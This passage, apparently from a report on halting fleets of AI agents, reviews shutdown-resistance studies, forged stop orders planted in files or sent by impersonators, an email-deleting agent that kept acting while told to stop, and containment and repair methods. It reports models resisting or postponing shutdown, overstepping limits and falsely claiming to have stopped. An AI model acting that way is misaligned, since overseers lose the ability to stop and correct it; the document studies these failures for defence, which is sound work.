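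The position of the halt affected whether the two OpenAI models noticed it. They mentioned it in none of 20 runs when it came at the end of a command's output, and in all 20 when it came as a message in the conversation. Even then, they ran about 2.5 more commands on average to finish the health check before mentioning the halt. Munirathinam accepts that they may have been wrapping up rather than defying the halt. The extra commands were harmless because they only read information, but two or three more actions by Dana's agent could include buying the ticket.

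An agent can also keep going after a notice if it was given permission earlier. In a smaller test, GPT-4o left in all five runs, but it carried on in four of five when its instructions said the server's owner had authorized the check. Requests milder than a stop had no measurable effect. Agents asked to slow down ran about as many commands as before, and none of the 100 that received a warning passed it on. An operator who wants a fleet to slow down needs a rate limit at the gateway.

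### The 2025 shutdown experiments

The best-known experiments on shutdown resistance are by Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, who ran more than 100,000 trials on 13 models available in 2025. Thorstad (2026) describes the set-up in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. Each model had to solve a list of math problems. Partway through, it received a notice that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems.

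OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. When the user's message told them to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that the shutdown took priority over every other instruction lowered its rate to 2 per cent. Some versions of the instruction worked less well. Munirathinam cites rates of up to 97 per cent in runs where the model was explicitly told to allow the shutdown.

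Thorstad argues that this is weak evidence that dangerous AI would be hard to shut down. The study used a single task in which nothing harmful could happen, and most of the resistance that remained under clear instructions came from Grok 4. The original instructions also conflicted, because a model could not both solve every problem and accept a shutdown. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that three leading models stopped resisting once someone explained how to shut down, which was to ask for the next problem. The models also stopped resisting when told that the purpose of the shutdown was to replace them with a more capable system, although a model trying to preserve itself should have resisted more.

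There is also a theoretical argument for expecting resistance. Thorstad sets out a proof by the philosopher Elliott Thornley that, under certain assumptions, an agent will try to prevent a shutdown whenever it prefers the outcome it expects if it keeps running. One assumption is that the agent cares only about outcomes and not about whether it interfered with the stop button. Thorstad's dog would rather eat what it finds on a walk but drops it when told to, and a designer could aim for an agent that treats stop orders the same way.

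Thorstad's objections make self-preservation a less likely explanation for the 2025 results, but they are less reassuring for someone who has to stop a fleet. A stop order nearly always interrupts unfinished work, so it normally conflicts with the agents' tasks. The operator may also have only a minute to write the order, so a result that depends on careful wording is hard to rely on.

*The Shadow Self* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models in invented workplace scenarios that contained no malicious instructions. When the agent faced shutdown or new restrictions, it took a risky action, such as deceiving someone or leaking private data, 15.8 per cent of the time. Most of these agents had not received and refused a stop order, so the figure is not a rate of disobedience and can't be used to predict how many agents would refuse one. It was also below the average of 20.9 per cent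 for all the scenarios, so the threat of shutdown did not provoke risky actions especially often.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether one model, GPT-4.1, behaved differently when told that a scenario was a test. It took risky actions in 75 of 400 scenarios described as simulated and 85 of 400 described as real. The difference is too small to mean much, but the results don't support the idea that models misbehave only when nothing appears to be at stake.

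### Results on 2026 models

Newer models obey far more often. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu et al., 2026) ran 63,000 tests on seven newer models. Each test inserted one of six stop orders into a recording of an agent partway through a programming job and logged the model's response. The orders had digital signatures, and the model could ask the harness to check the signature before deciding whether to obey.

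Biyani and colleagues counted a response as non-compliant if the model refused, postponed the stop or carried on working. The rate ranged from zero to 11.7 per cent, with the highest figure for Qwen 3.8 27B on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks. The rate does not count empty or garbled responses that contained neither a stop nor further work. Claude Fable 5, for example, had no non-compliant responses on Terminal-Bench but gave a valid stop response only 93.9 per cent of the time. In a fleet of 4,000, the operator would have to check the status of about 244 agents.

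The table therefore shows how often each model gave a valid stop response on Terminal-Bench. The last column comes from a separate test in which the researchers hid a forged stop order in a file or query result that the agent read, so stopping is a mistake in that test.

| Model | Stopped on a signed order | Stopped on an unsigned order | Stopped on a forged order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.7% | 96.3% | 12 of 32 |
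| Grok 4.6 | 99.4% | 92.7% | 15 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.8% | 96.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 94.1% | 70.9% | 5 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 93.9% | 77.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 73.9% | 52.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 71.5% | 93.3% | 5 of 32 |

Six of the seven models stopped more often when the order had a signature. DeepSeek did much worse, probably because the signed version required a more exact response format. A fifth of its responses contained neither a valid stop nor any work. A security measure that complicates the order can therefore make some agents harder to stop.

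In tests based on real developers' sessions, about 61 per cent of the non-compliant responses came after the harness had confirmed that the stop order's signature was valid. Some models wrote that the task came first or was nearly finished. Kimi K3 treated an order about a nearly exhausted budget as a deadline, writing "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". Others called the order suspicious, often without checking the signature. Many gave no reason, and a stated reason may not be the real cause.

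The tests based on developers' sessions also help to answer the objection that shutdown experiments are contrived. Two other AI models rated these transcripts about as test-like as transcripts of ordinary use. Qwen still failed to comply in 6.1 per cent of them, Kimi and DeepSeek in just under 2 per cent, and the other four models in none.

However, these were recordings, and the harness blocked any further commands, so the results show a model's first response to an order, not whether a live agent would stay stopped. The tests also could not detect an agent that tried to prevent the operator from sending an order. All the tasks involved software, so an agent that books travel might behave differently.

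### Obeying a stop order from the wrong person

The forged orders show a trade-off between obeying genuine stop orders and resisting fake ones. Gemini was among the most obedient models when the order was genuine, but it also stopped for 26 of the 32 forgeries. Qwen stopped for none of the forgeries, but it ignored nearly half of the genuine unsigned orders. If the travel company's agents all read the same hotel website, someone who could edit one page might be able to halt many of them with a forged order. Biyani and colleagues gave the models no way to check signatures in this test, so the results don't show how much a signature would help.

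*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira and colleagues, 2026) describes similar mistakes by live agents that could send email and use the chat service Discord. In one of its cases, mentioned earlier, a stranger took the owner's display name and got an agent to shut down. The agent had caught the same trick in a shared channel by noticing that the account's ID did not match the owner's. It fell for the trick when the stranger opened a private channel, because it had no record there of the earlier attempt.

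In another case, the agent had published researchers' names without their consent. One of them demanded that it leave the server, and it agreed, although only its owner had the authority to order that. It announced "I'm done responding" more than a dozen times but kept replying whenever someone new addressed it, because it had no means of muting itself. If an operator had asked during this time whether it had stopped, it would have falsely said yes. After more than an hour, the owner told it to stay, and it did.

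A forged order can also spread from one agent to others. A researcher persuaded the same agent to follow rules in an online document that the researcher could edit, then added a "holiday" on which the agent was supposed to get other agents to shut down. The agent tried to do so, and it also shared the document with other agents.

### The agent that kept deleting email

In February 2026, an agent built on OpenClaw deleted more than 200 emails belonging to Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs. According to TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026), Yue had told it to suggest what to archive or delete but do nothing until she approved. The agent had followed this instruction for weeks on a test inbox before she connected it to her main one.

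Krebs on Security (2026) describes screenshots in which the agent kept deleting while Yue ordered it to stop. In the exchange that Willison reproduced, one of the agent's commands was labeled "Nuclear option" and targeted everything older than 15 February that was not on its keep list. Yue wrote that she could not stop the agent from her phone and had to run to the computer it was working on.

The published accounts rest on Yue's posts, which do not show whether her messages reached the model in time, so the model may only appear to have defied a stop order. The fault may have been in OpenClaw's harness, which recognizes certain phrases as commands to stop. Version 2026.2.24, from about the same time, added several, according to its release notes, including "please stop", "do not do that" and "STOP OPENCLAW!!!". Earlier versions presumably did not recognize these. The notes do not mention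 Yue, so the connection to her case is a guess.

Even in the new version, a stop phrase works only if it is the entire message. If someone panics and adds an explanation, the harness could still treat the message as ordinary conversation. A stop button that sends a fixed command to the harness would avoid this problem.

### Why copies can fail together

Suppose a company sends a stop order to 5,000 copies of an agent, and each has a 1 per cent chance of ignoring it. If the copies fail independently, about 50 will keep running, and the number will almost always be between 30 and 70. The company could shut those down by hand. Sending the order again would probably leave one or none.

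But the copies share the same weights and probably the same standing instructions, and they all receive an order in the same words. In the extreme case, a 1 per cent failure rate means that 99 orders out of 100 stop every copy and the other one stops none. The average number of copies that carry on is still 50 per order, but when an order fails, all 5,000 carry on. Repeating the failed order would not help, because every copy would ignore it again for the same reason.

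The truth is probably somewhere in between. Let n be the number of copies, p the chance that each ignores the order, and ρ the correlation between any two copies, which is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if they always do the same thing. The typical variation in the number that carry on (its standard deviation) is then:

√[n × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)]

If each of 5,000 copies has a 1 per cent chance of continuing to act after a stop order, the average number that continue is 50. The standard deviation is about 7 if failures are uncorrelated, but about 157 if the correlation between any two copies' failures is only 0.1. Several hundred agents could then carry on, even though the average is still 50. A drill would also be less informative than it seems, because at that correlation testing all 5,000 copies provides about as much information about the failure rate as testing 10 independent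 agents.

None of these studies measured the correlation within a fleet, but several results suggest that it could be large. GPT-4o mini carried on in all 40 of Munirathinam's mid-task runs. In Biyani and colleagues' unsigned tests on Terminal-Bench, Fable 5 failed to stop 4 per cent of the time when the order said that a human overseer had requested an emergency halt, and 70 per cent of the time when it said that the agent had used 95 per cent of its token budget. In a fleet of 5,000, the second wording could leave 3,500 agents running instead of 200. Each rate comes from only 50 tests, but the gap is too wide to be chance.

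Timing can also affect compliance. Qwen did not comply with signed orders in 21.6 per cent of tests when the order came in the first tenth of a Terminal-Bench recording, but in only 2.9 per cent when it came in the last tenth. If a company restarts a whole fleet at once, all its agents will be near the beginning of their tasks and may be less likely to comply.

Making the models' output more random is unlikely to solve the problem. When Chen and colleagues adjusted the setting that controls randomness in GPT-4.1, its rate of risky actions barely changed. A company can do more by testing several wordings of the stop order in advance, at different points in real tasks, and keeping a differently worded second order ready. Running part of the fleet on another model would also reduce the chance that every agent fails to stop, if the other model stops at least as reliably.

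### Using a message with a deadline

Munirathinam's last experiment compared asking an agent to stop with having the harness stop it. The harness searched every tool result for the halt notice and ended the agent's loop as soon as it found one. This stopped all 120 runs across six models, with no false alarms in 60 runs without a notice. When the harness left the choice to the models on the same task, only 28 of 120 runs stopped, 20 of them on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the agents took 195 further actions in total.

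The perfect score is unsurprising, because the model has no chance to respond once the harness finds the notice. The experiment mainly confirms that the code worked with tool calls from six models, using simulated tools. But the comparison shows how much less reliable a stop order is when it depends on the model's cooperation.

It is still worth messaging agents that are unlikely to resist before stopping them, because they can reply with the state of their work. Dana's agent might report that it has paid for the flight, is waiting for the hotel and has set a timer for six o'clock. The travel company could first block purchases at the gateway, then ask every agent for such a report and allow 30 seconds for replies. The harness would then end every agent's loop, even if the agent had reported that it was finished.

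Staff could use the replies as a starting list of unfinished work, but they would have to check it against the airline's and hotels' records. The replies would not confirm that any agent had stopped.

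## Stopping only the affected agents

Suppose one of the travel company's agents writes a fare list with the wrong prices. Halting all 4,000 agents would prevent any purchase at those prices, but most of them have never seen the list, and their customers would wait for no reason. The company could instead stop only the agents the fault has reached, if it can identify them before they act.

### Why stopping the source fails

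Stopping the agent that wrote the list helps only until another agent reads it. The second agent can then use its own credentials to buy tickets at the wrong prices, even if the first has been stopped.

An error can spread through a whole team of agents. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, planted an outdated notice about a data source in teams of agents built on six frameworks. In five of the six, every agent came to rely on the notice, even in some teams where one agent was assigned to review the others' work. In two frameworks where a central agent coordinates the rest, an error that began with the coordinator reached every agent, while one that began with a worker reached only 10 to 16 per cent.

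Agents can also continue unsafe work that other agents started. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) gave models a half-finished task in which an earlier agent was about to take a prohibited action, and told them to continue. In four model set-ups, the models took the action in 40 to 95 per cent of scenarios, compared with 0 to 5 per cent on normal tasks. They were also more likely to take it when continuing the task than when directly asked to. The researchers used a modified model to write the earlier agents' unsafe histories, so the figures don't measure how often agents pass on such work in practice.

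### Who started whom, and who read what

Zhan and colleagues built Airlock to stop only the affected agents. It runs on EdgeCitadel, their software for connecting agents on different machines. The service on each machine logs delegations, messages and external actions, and Airlock combines these logs into two records.

One is the delegation tree, which shows which agent started which. In Airlock, the tree also limits permissions, because a subagent can never receive a permission that its parent lacks.

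The other is a graph that links each piece of data to the agents that read it, and each agent to whatever it wrote afterwards. It also links each turn of a conversation to the next, because the agent's memory carries over.

An agent in one branch of the tree can read a file that an agent in another branch wrote, so the tree alone isn't enough to identify every affected agent. Zhu and Wang's method shuts down everything that depends on a withdrawn permission, but it would miss an agent that read the wrong fare list while working under its own valid permission.

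When an alert identifies a faulty piece of data, Airlock follows the graph forward from it. An agent counts as affected only if it read a piece of data after that data went bad. If an agent doesn't declare which of its inputs it used, Airlock assumes it used all of them, so Airlock is more likely to stop too many agents than too few.

*Poster* (Zhan, Zhang and Haddadi, 2026) describes an earlier version of EdgeCitadel in which the recorder only monitored traffic, so it could crash without disturbing the agents but couldn't hold back a message. In Airlock, every action must pass through the service on its machine. This adds 0.2 to 0.8 seconds to each handoff, but complete jobs took about as long as on A2A because the agents' own work takes most of the time.

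### A corrupted schedule in a smart home

Zhan and colleagues illustrate the problem with three agents that run a smart home:

1. A planner writes a schedule for the devices when the system starts. One entry is wrong.
2. An assistant reads the schedule. It answers users' requests, about 30 per cent of which involve switching a desk lamp.
3. The schedule stays in the assistant's memory, so everything the assistant does from then on depends on it.
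4. Some of the requests lead to faulty lamp commands.

The third agent, which handles automation, switches two other devices every five seconds and never reads the schedule. A trace from the bad entry therefore reaches the assistant and the lamp but not the automation agent.

In the late-alert test, the alert comes 15 seconds after the assistant starts work. By then, seven faulty lamp commands have typically gone through, and 13 more are still preventable. Cancelling queued commands would prevent few of those 13, because the assistant hasn't issued most of them yet. In the researchers' other workflows, agents had issued only one of 76 preventable actions when the alert came.

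The table compares several responses. *G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes one, a system that looks for suspicious agents after each round of conversation and cuts their outgoing links for the next round.

| Response to the late alert | Faulty lamp commands after the alert | Answers based on the bad schedule | Automation commands carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 33 | 10 |
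| Reject the planner's output | 13 | 33 | 10 |
| Cut the planner's future links (G-Safeguard) | 11 | 33 | 10 |
| Stop the planner's team | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Block all devices | 0 | 33 | 0 |
| Airlock: full quarantine | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Airlock: minimum cut | 0 | 33 | 10 |

Rejecting the planner's output works perfectly, but only if the alert comes before the assistant reads the schedule. Stopping the team protects the lamp by ending the assistant's service. Blocking all devices also stops the automation, which was working properly.

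Both of Airlock's methods block the faulty commands and leave the automation running. In this example, quarantine does no better than stopping the team, because the fault never spread beyond it. The minimum cut keeps the assistant available, but none of its answers after the late alert were correct. The researchers had set Airlock to protect devices, not answers. The travel company would need to choose carefully what to protect, since a wrong price quote can also do harm.

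### Quarantine and the minimum cut

Full quarantine, Airlock's default, pauses every affected agent, blocks its external actions and holds back any affected data it has written. It requires no calculation beyond the trace.

The minimum cut is the set of blocks that separates the affected agents from the actions the operator wants to protect while holding up the least healthy work.

Suppose a planning agent and a quoting agent have both read the wrong fare list. Both send work to a buying agent, which buys flights. The quoting agent can also pay for hotels itself.

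| Link | Healthy jobs that a block would hold up |
|---|---|
| Planning agent to buying agent | 3 |
| Quoting agent to buying agent | 4 |
| Buying agent to airline | 5 |
| Quoting agent to hotel payments | 2 |

A wrong price can lead to a hotel payment only through the last link, so the company has to block that link, which holds up 2 jobs. To protect the airline purchases, it can block either both links into the buying agent, which holds up 3 + 4 = 7 jobs, or the buying agent's link to the airline, which holds up 5. The least disruptive way to protect both kinds of payment therefore holds up 5 + 2 = 7 jobs. If pausing the planning agent would hold up 6 jobs and pausing the quoting agent 8, full quarantine would hold up 14.

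We can check that no complete cut has a lower cost by treating each link as a pipe that can carry as many units of water as its cost. The pipes could carry 3 units from the planning agent through the buying agent to the airline, 2 from the quoting agent, also through the buying agent to the airline, and 2 from the quoting agent to the hotels. A complete cut has to stop all 7 units, so it must cost at least 7.

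This method is fast on large graphs. Airlock takes about a tenth of a second, mostly to build the graph. The problem becomes much harder when one switch blocks links at several agents, as revoking a shared credential does. In that case, Airlock tries the combinations or uses a slower solver.

### Counting only the switches that act in time

The lowest-cost cut doesn't help if it takes effect too late. Suppose the buying agent could buy a ticket at the wrong price within one second, but the switch that blocks its purchases takes two seconds to act. The company then has to block both links into the buying agent instead, which raises the total cost to 3 + 4 + 2 = 9, assuming those switches are fast enough.

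Airlock counts a switch toward the cut only if

current time + 0.05 seconds + expected delay of the switch < earliest time the action could take effect

The expected delay is 0.4 seconds by default, but the slowest 1 per cent of commands at the busiest site could take 2.3 seconds or more.

Zhan and colleagues also tested a version of the cut that ignored deadlines. When they added a four-second delay to every command, this version let a faulty action through in one of 12 runs, while the full version let none through. Deadlines matter because a switch can't prevent an action that has already happened, but one failure is weak evidence of how often they matter.

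### Blocking broadly, then releasing

The agents keep working while Airlock calculates, and its estimates of the delays may be wrong. It therefore starts with more blocks than it expects to need:

1. When the alert arrives, Airlock sends out the cheapest cut it can find. It also tells the machines to hold new messages and actions from every agent on the affected side of the cut. If a harmful action may be very close, it blocks everything leaving the affected agents.
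2. Each machine confirms its blocks and reports how far its log had got at that moment. Airlock waits until it has read every log up to that point, because a message sent just before a block may have affected another agent.
3. Airlock traces the fault again with the complete logs, recalculates the cut and releases the holds it no longer needs.

In a simplified model of this procedure, leaving out the wider hold on new messages let faulty actions through in 31 of 400 runs. Zhan and colleagues prove that with all the steps in place, no affected action can reach a protected device once the second step is complete. The proof doesn't cover actions that take effect before then. In their main tests, the second step was complete after a median of 0.18 seconds, and within 0.55 seconds in nine out of ten runs.

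### How well it worked

The main comparison used teams of seven agents, with both early and late alerts. A run counted as clean if no faulty action took effect after the alert.

| Response | Clean runs out of 54 | Healthy work kept (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Reject the source's output | 3 | 100% |
| Cut the source's future links (G-Safeguard) | 12 | 100% |
| Stop the source's team | 15 | 99% |
| Block all protected actions | 54 | 65% |
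| Stop every task downstream of the source | 54 | 38% |
| Airlock: full quarantine | 54 | 83% |
| Airlock: minimum cut | 54 | 100% |

Stopping the team worked much less well here than in the smart home because the fault often spread between teams. A2A's built-in controls presented a similar trade-off. Cancelling only the faulty agent was clean in 12 of 42 runs, while cancelling every agent was clean in all 42 but kept none of the healthy work.

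The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older methods. Xie and colleagues' own system checks the claims in each message before delivering it, and kept the error out of the final result in at least 89 per cent of runs. The Airlock paper tested only a simple block on the source, often applied after other agents had read its output.

The difference between Airlock's own methods is also less clear than the medians suggest. Over 48 matched runs, the minimum cut kept only about 4 percentage points more work than quarantine, a difference that could be due to chance. When affected agents constantly took extra actions and started new tasks, the minimum cut kept all the healthy work, while quarantine kept 54 per cent. But in 1,860 simulated runs with spreading faults, the minimum cut kept slightly less work. Quarantine also needs fewer than half as many control messages, so it seems a sensible default.

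The researchers then tried Airlock with real language models that prepared meeting rooms from a shared calendar. Every model that read a planted wrong booking accepted it. After the alert, no wrong lamp commands or announcements got through under either quarantine or the minimum cut. When the central planner had read the wrong booking, quarantine left all six of the users' questions unanswered, while the minimum cut let the assistant answer five correctly. This is better evidence for the cut than the smart-home example, where all the answers it preserved were wrong.

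### What tracing can miss

Airlock assumes that its logs record every way agents can influence each other or the outside world. Wu and colleagues show that a system can easily violate this assumption. They tested mini-SWE-agent, a coding agent that can run each task in its own container. The containers shared a network by default, and the researchers used it to pass data between two supposedly separate runs. A trace that relied on the official message log would have missed this transfer.

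Zhan and colleagues assume that agents don't try to evade the system and that the services keeping the logs can be trusted. Their guarantee also depends on the alert identifying the true source. When the alert identified only a downstream symptom and Airlock started from its top suspect, 27 of 36 runs were clean. All nine failures came from a workflow in which the real source had also fed other branches.

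Tracing can also mark too much. In a trial with three coding agents, three pieces of outdated text led Airlock to mark 11 of the 22 entries on a shared board. An agent that opened a faulty document to repair it was also marked as affected, so people need a way to declare repaired work clean.

Scale is a more immediate problem for large fleets. In the biggest stress test, which had 63 agents, only one of 22 runs was clean. With the agents spread over 63 sites, the logs typically reached the central coordinator more than 50 seconds late, so faulty actions took effect before Airlock detected them. Airlock did detect that its information was incomplete, so it never reported that it had contained the fault, and it didn't release any blocks early. The researchers say the coordinator falls behind with more than roughly ten agents on three machines. They suggest dividing its work among several coordinators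 but haven't tested this.

Even a successful stop leaves the bad information in the agents' memories. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of methods for tracing agents' actions, finds that most systems detect or block unsafe behavior but do little to repair it. Deleting the original entry isn't enough, because an agent may have saved conclusions based on it. The method in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) traces those conclusions and keeps any that have independent support. The method corrected the failed answer in 85 per cent of 150 test cases, compared with 77 per cent when a language model chose the repairs. But the error later returned in 27 per cent of cases, compared with 12 per cent with the language model. An affected agent should therefore stay paused until someone has checked its memory.

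### When to halt everything

Tracing helps when a fault is in data that only some agents have read. If the fault is in the model or harness that all the agents share, any of them may start to misbehave without reading anything from the others. The operator should then halt every agent that uses the faulty version.

The operator should also halt everything if the agents may be trying to avoid a stop or may have tampered with the logs. The July incident met both conditions. Even with perfect logs, a trace through the message board would probably have marked most of the 1,200 agents that used it as affected. The agents on another model that picked up the stolen signing key would have been harder to trace. They found it in a part of the cache that, according to OpenAI, anyone could read anonymously, so a log of those reads might not have shown which agents made them.

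In less extreme cases, the decision depends on the cost of missing an agent. Suppose halting the travel company's whole fleet costs £20,000, while stopping 400 traced agents costs £2,000. If missing an affected agent would cause £200,000 of bad bookings, the selective stop is cheaper only if the chance of a miss is below 9 per cent (£18,000 saved ÷ £200,000). Nobody could justify an estimate that low for a fleet of 4,000 when the prototype fails at 63 agents.

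An operator who isn't sure which agents are affected can pause the whole fleet, trace the fault, and then release the agents found to be unaffected. Like Airlock, this approach blocks broadly first, but it covers the entire fleet. The pause also gives slow logs time to arrive. Healthy agents lose some time, but far less than if they stayed paused until the company had repaired everything. OpenAI did something similar with its riskiest research workloads after the July incident.

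## Dealing with unfinished and completed actions

When a fleet of agents stops, its work stays as the agents left it. A customer may have paid for a flight but have no hotel, and a room may be on hold for someone whose agent no longer exists. The amount an operator has to repair depends partly on how the agents stopped.

### Finishing current work or killing at once

A common compromise is to ask a program to finish and kill it if it takes too long. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running containers across many machines, does this when someone deletes a pod:

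1. Kubernetes marks the pod as terminating, starts a countdown (30 seconds by default) and begins directing new requests elsewhere.
2. If the developer has supplied a clean-up command, Kubernetes runs it while the countdown continues.
3. Kubernetes sends the program a termination signal. A program written to handle the signal can finish its current work, save it and exit.
4. If the program is still running when the countdown ends, Kubernetes sends a kill signal, which no program can catch or delay.

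When the termination signal arrives, an agent's harness can use the countdown to stop requesting new steps from the model, wait for the current tool call to return, record the result and exit. If Dana's agent is buying a ticket at that moment, its log will show the ticket. The countdown has to be longer than the slowest tool call, or the kill will interrupt the purchase. The signal also has to reach the harness. If a shell script started the harness, the script may not pass the signal on, and the agent will keep working for 30 seconds until it is killed.

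An operator can skip the countdown by forcing the deletion. Kubernetes then removes the pod from its records without waiting for confirmation that the program has ended, so the program may keep running after the record is gone.

A grace period is dangerous if the agents can start new actions during it. The fleet of 5,000 agents in the earlier example takes 250 actions a second, so 30 seconds would allow 7,500 more. A hijacked agent could use the time to copy a key, and an agent deleting someone's email would delete more of it. The harness or gateway should therefore refuse new actions immediately and use the grace period only for requests already sent. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that blocks new tool calls and waits for the current ones to finish before it saves an agent's state. If the agents may have taken control of the harness, the operator can't rely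 on it to refuse new actions, and has to kill it and sort out the interrupted actions afterwards.

### When standing still does harm

On 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker that they can proceed. Waymo later said that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day. But so many cars sent requests at once that a backlog formed. Some cars waited in the road, which added to the congestion, and Waymo suspended its service.

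Waiting was cautious for one car but became unsafe when many cars waited in the same streets. A company that pauses its agents until a person reviews each one could create a similar backlog. If ten people review the travel company's 4,000 agents at two minutes each, the last customer waits more than 13 hours. By then, fares will have changed and some hotels will have released the rooms they were holding.

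An agent is in a safe state if it can stay there without the harm growing. Dana's agent can safely stop before it pays for anything. Stopping after paying for the flight but before paying for the hotel is worse. If Dana had asked it to change an existing booking, the worst time to stop would be after it had cancelled the old ticket but before it had bought the new one, because she might lose her seat altogether.

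Developers can mark such moments in advance and tell the harness not to pause there. If an agent is changing a booking, the harness could buy the new ticket first, or hand the case to a person if the stop order leaves no time to finish. This works only for short sequences, because an agent that could postpone every stop by starting another sequence would never have to stop.

### Not started, completed or unknown

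Once the agents have stopped, the operator can sort their actions into three groups:

- **Not started:** the harness never sent the request, so there is nothing to repair.
- **Completed:** the outside service has confirmed the action.
- **Unknown:** the harness sent the request but has no record of a reply.

Actions whose outcome is unknown need attention first, because a wrong guess about whether they succeeded can cause further errors. For example, if the operator assumes that a payment failed and sends it again, the customer may be charged twice. Assuming that it succeeded may lead the company to ship goods that nobody has paid for.

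*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured how often retrying goes wrong. In its main experiment, a simulated service carried out an agent's action, but its reply never arrived. When the harness simply tried again, the action happened twice in 53 per cent of trials. These trials used two small Llama models, but the problem persisted with newer ones, at 51 per cent for GLM 5.2 and 66 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

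An idempotency key, the label that stays the same on every attempt, can prevent this:

1. Before sending a request, the harness creates a key for the action and saves it.
2. The service carries out the action and stores the key with the result.
3. If another request arrives with the same key, the service returns the stored result without acting again.

The second step depends entirely on the service. Sah and colleagues attached keys to every request that changed something, but only three of the 12 tasks used services that checked the keys. Agents recovered every time on those three tasks, but across all 12, duplicates fell only from 53 to 45 per cent. When they made every service check keys, recovery by the two newer models rose from 33 to 97 per cent.

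An operator can't add an idempotency key to a request that an agent has already sent, so developers have to make agents include these keys before any emergency. Services often delete old keys, sometimes after about a day. If a fleet stays paused for a week, resending a request that would have been safe to repeat on the first day could charge the customer again.

Resending a request with its key helps only if the operator wants the action to happen. If a faulty agent tried to buy the wrong plane ticket, the operator should look up the purchase rather than resend the request. If the purchase doesn't appear, it may still be in progress, so someone has to check again after the longest time the airline could take to process it.

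Checking whether an action took effect before retrying it helps even without keys. On four tasks with several steps, this raised the recovery rate after lost replies from 43 to 75 per cent. It helped much less when a fault interrupted a change partway through. Retrying alone never recovered from such faults, with or without keys, while checking first recovered from 26 per cent of them, all in one task. In another task, an interrupted Git command left a lock file, and Git would not run until someone removed it. An operator should therefore expect half-finished changes to need individual repair.

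### Sagas and compensation

Completed actions may also need repair if the agents should not have taken them. *Sagas*, a 1987 paper by Garcia-Molina and Salem, proposed a way to do this for database jobs that ran so long that other users could not wait for them to finish. The method divides a job into steps that take effect separately and gives each step a compensation, which is an action that undoes the step.

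If T₁ to Tₙ are the steps and C₁ to Cₙ their compensations, a saga has two acceptable outcomes. Either every step happens:

T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ

or the job stops after some step j, and the system compensates for the completed steps in reverse order:

T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁

A compensation does not have to restore the exact earlier state. Cancelling a seat reservation makes the seat available again, but it should leave in place any reservations other people have made in the meantime.

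Suppose a shop's agents are handling 1,000 customer orders when the shop kills them. Each order has three steps: reserve the stock, charge the card and email the customer. The shop's log shows how far each order had got:

| Last entry in the log | Orders |
|---|---|
| Nothing sent | 200 |
| Stock reserved | 150 |
| Charge sent, no reply | 100 |
| Card charged | 250 |
| Email sent, no reply | 40 |
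| Email confirmed | 260 |

The shop doesn't know what happened to 140 of these orders. It looks up the 100 charges by their keys and finds that 70 went through. The email service's records show that 25 of the 40 emails went out. If the shop had resent all 100 charges without keys, 70 customers would have paid twice.

The shop can now either finish the orders or cancel them:

| What has happened | Orders | Actions to finish each order | Actions to cancel it |
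|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 200 | 3 | 0 |
| Stock reserved | 180 | 2 | 1 |
| Stock reserved, card charged | 335 | 1 | 2 |
| All three steps | 285 | 0 | 3 |
| **Total actions** | | **1,295** | **1,705** |

If the orders are correct and the shop killed the agents for some other reason, finishing them takes less work than cancelling them, and the customers get what they wanted. If the agents charged the wrong price, the shop may have to cancel the orders, or it could finish them and refund the difference.

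To cancel, the shop undoes the steps in reverse order, as in a saga. It corrects 285 emails, refunds 620 charges and then releases 800 reservations. If it released the stock first and a refund then failed, a customer would have paid for an item that the shop could already have sold to someone else.

The three steps differ in how far the shop can undo them:

| Step | Repair | What remains |
|---|---|---|
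| Reserve stock | Reverse it by releasing the stock | Usually nothing, unless another customer found the item sold out |
| Charge card | Offset it with a refund | A delay, two entries on the statement and perhaps a fee |
| Send email | Neither reverse nor offset it, only send a correction | The customer has read the first email |

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three conditions for restoring something exactly. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the person or program making the repair must be able to write it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the change. The stock reservation normally meets all three. The charge does not, because a bank has already acted on it, and neither does the email once the customer has opened it.

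Waghmare and Sufi also classified 536 tools that agents can use. They labeled 333 as changing nothing and 115, more than half of the rest, as irreversible. These labels are drafts. One of the two later rated 148 of the tools with an AI assistant and agreed with only 75 of the labels. Most of the ratings that differed put the tool in a class that is harder to undo, so the drafts may overstate how easily the tools' effects can be reversed.

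Compensations can fail like any other action, as *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out. If 2 per cent of the shop's 620 refunds fail at first, about 12 customers will still be owed money. The shop has to retry those refunds, and each refund needs its own idempotency key so that nobody is refunded twice. Someone also has to deal with the refunds that keep failing, for example because a customer has closed the account.

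A compensation can also interfere with work that other agents have done since. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) notes that undoing one agent's actions may require coordination with others running at the same time. If a warehouse agent has already shipped an order, releasing the stock reserved for it would make the shop's records wrong. The shop would have to ask for the parcel back instead.

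### Accounts, keys and jobs that outlast the agents

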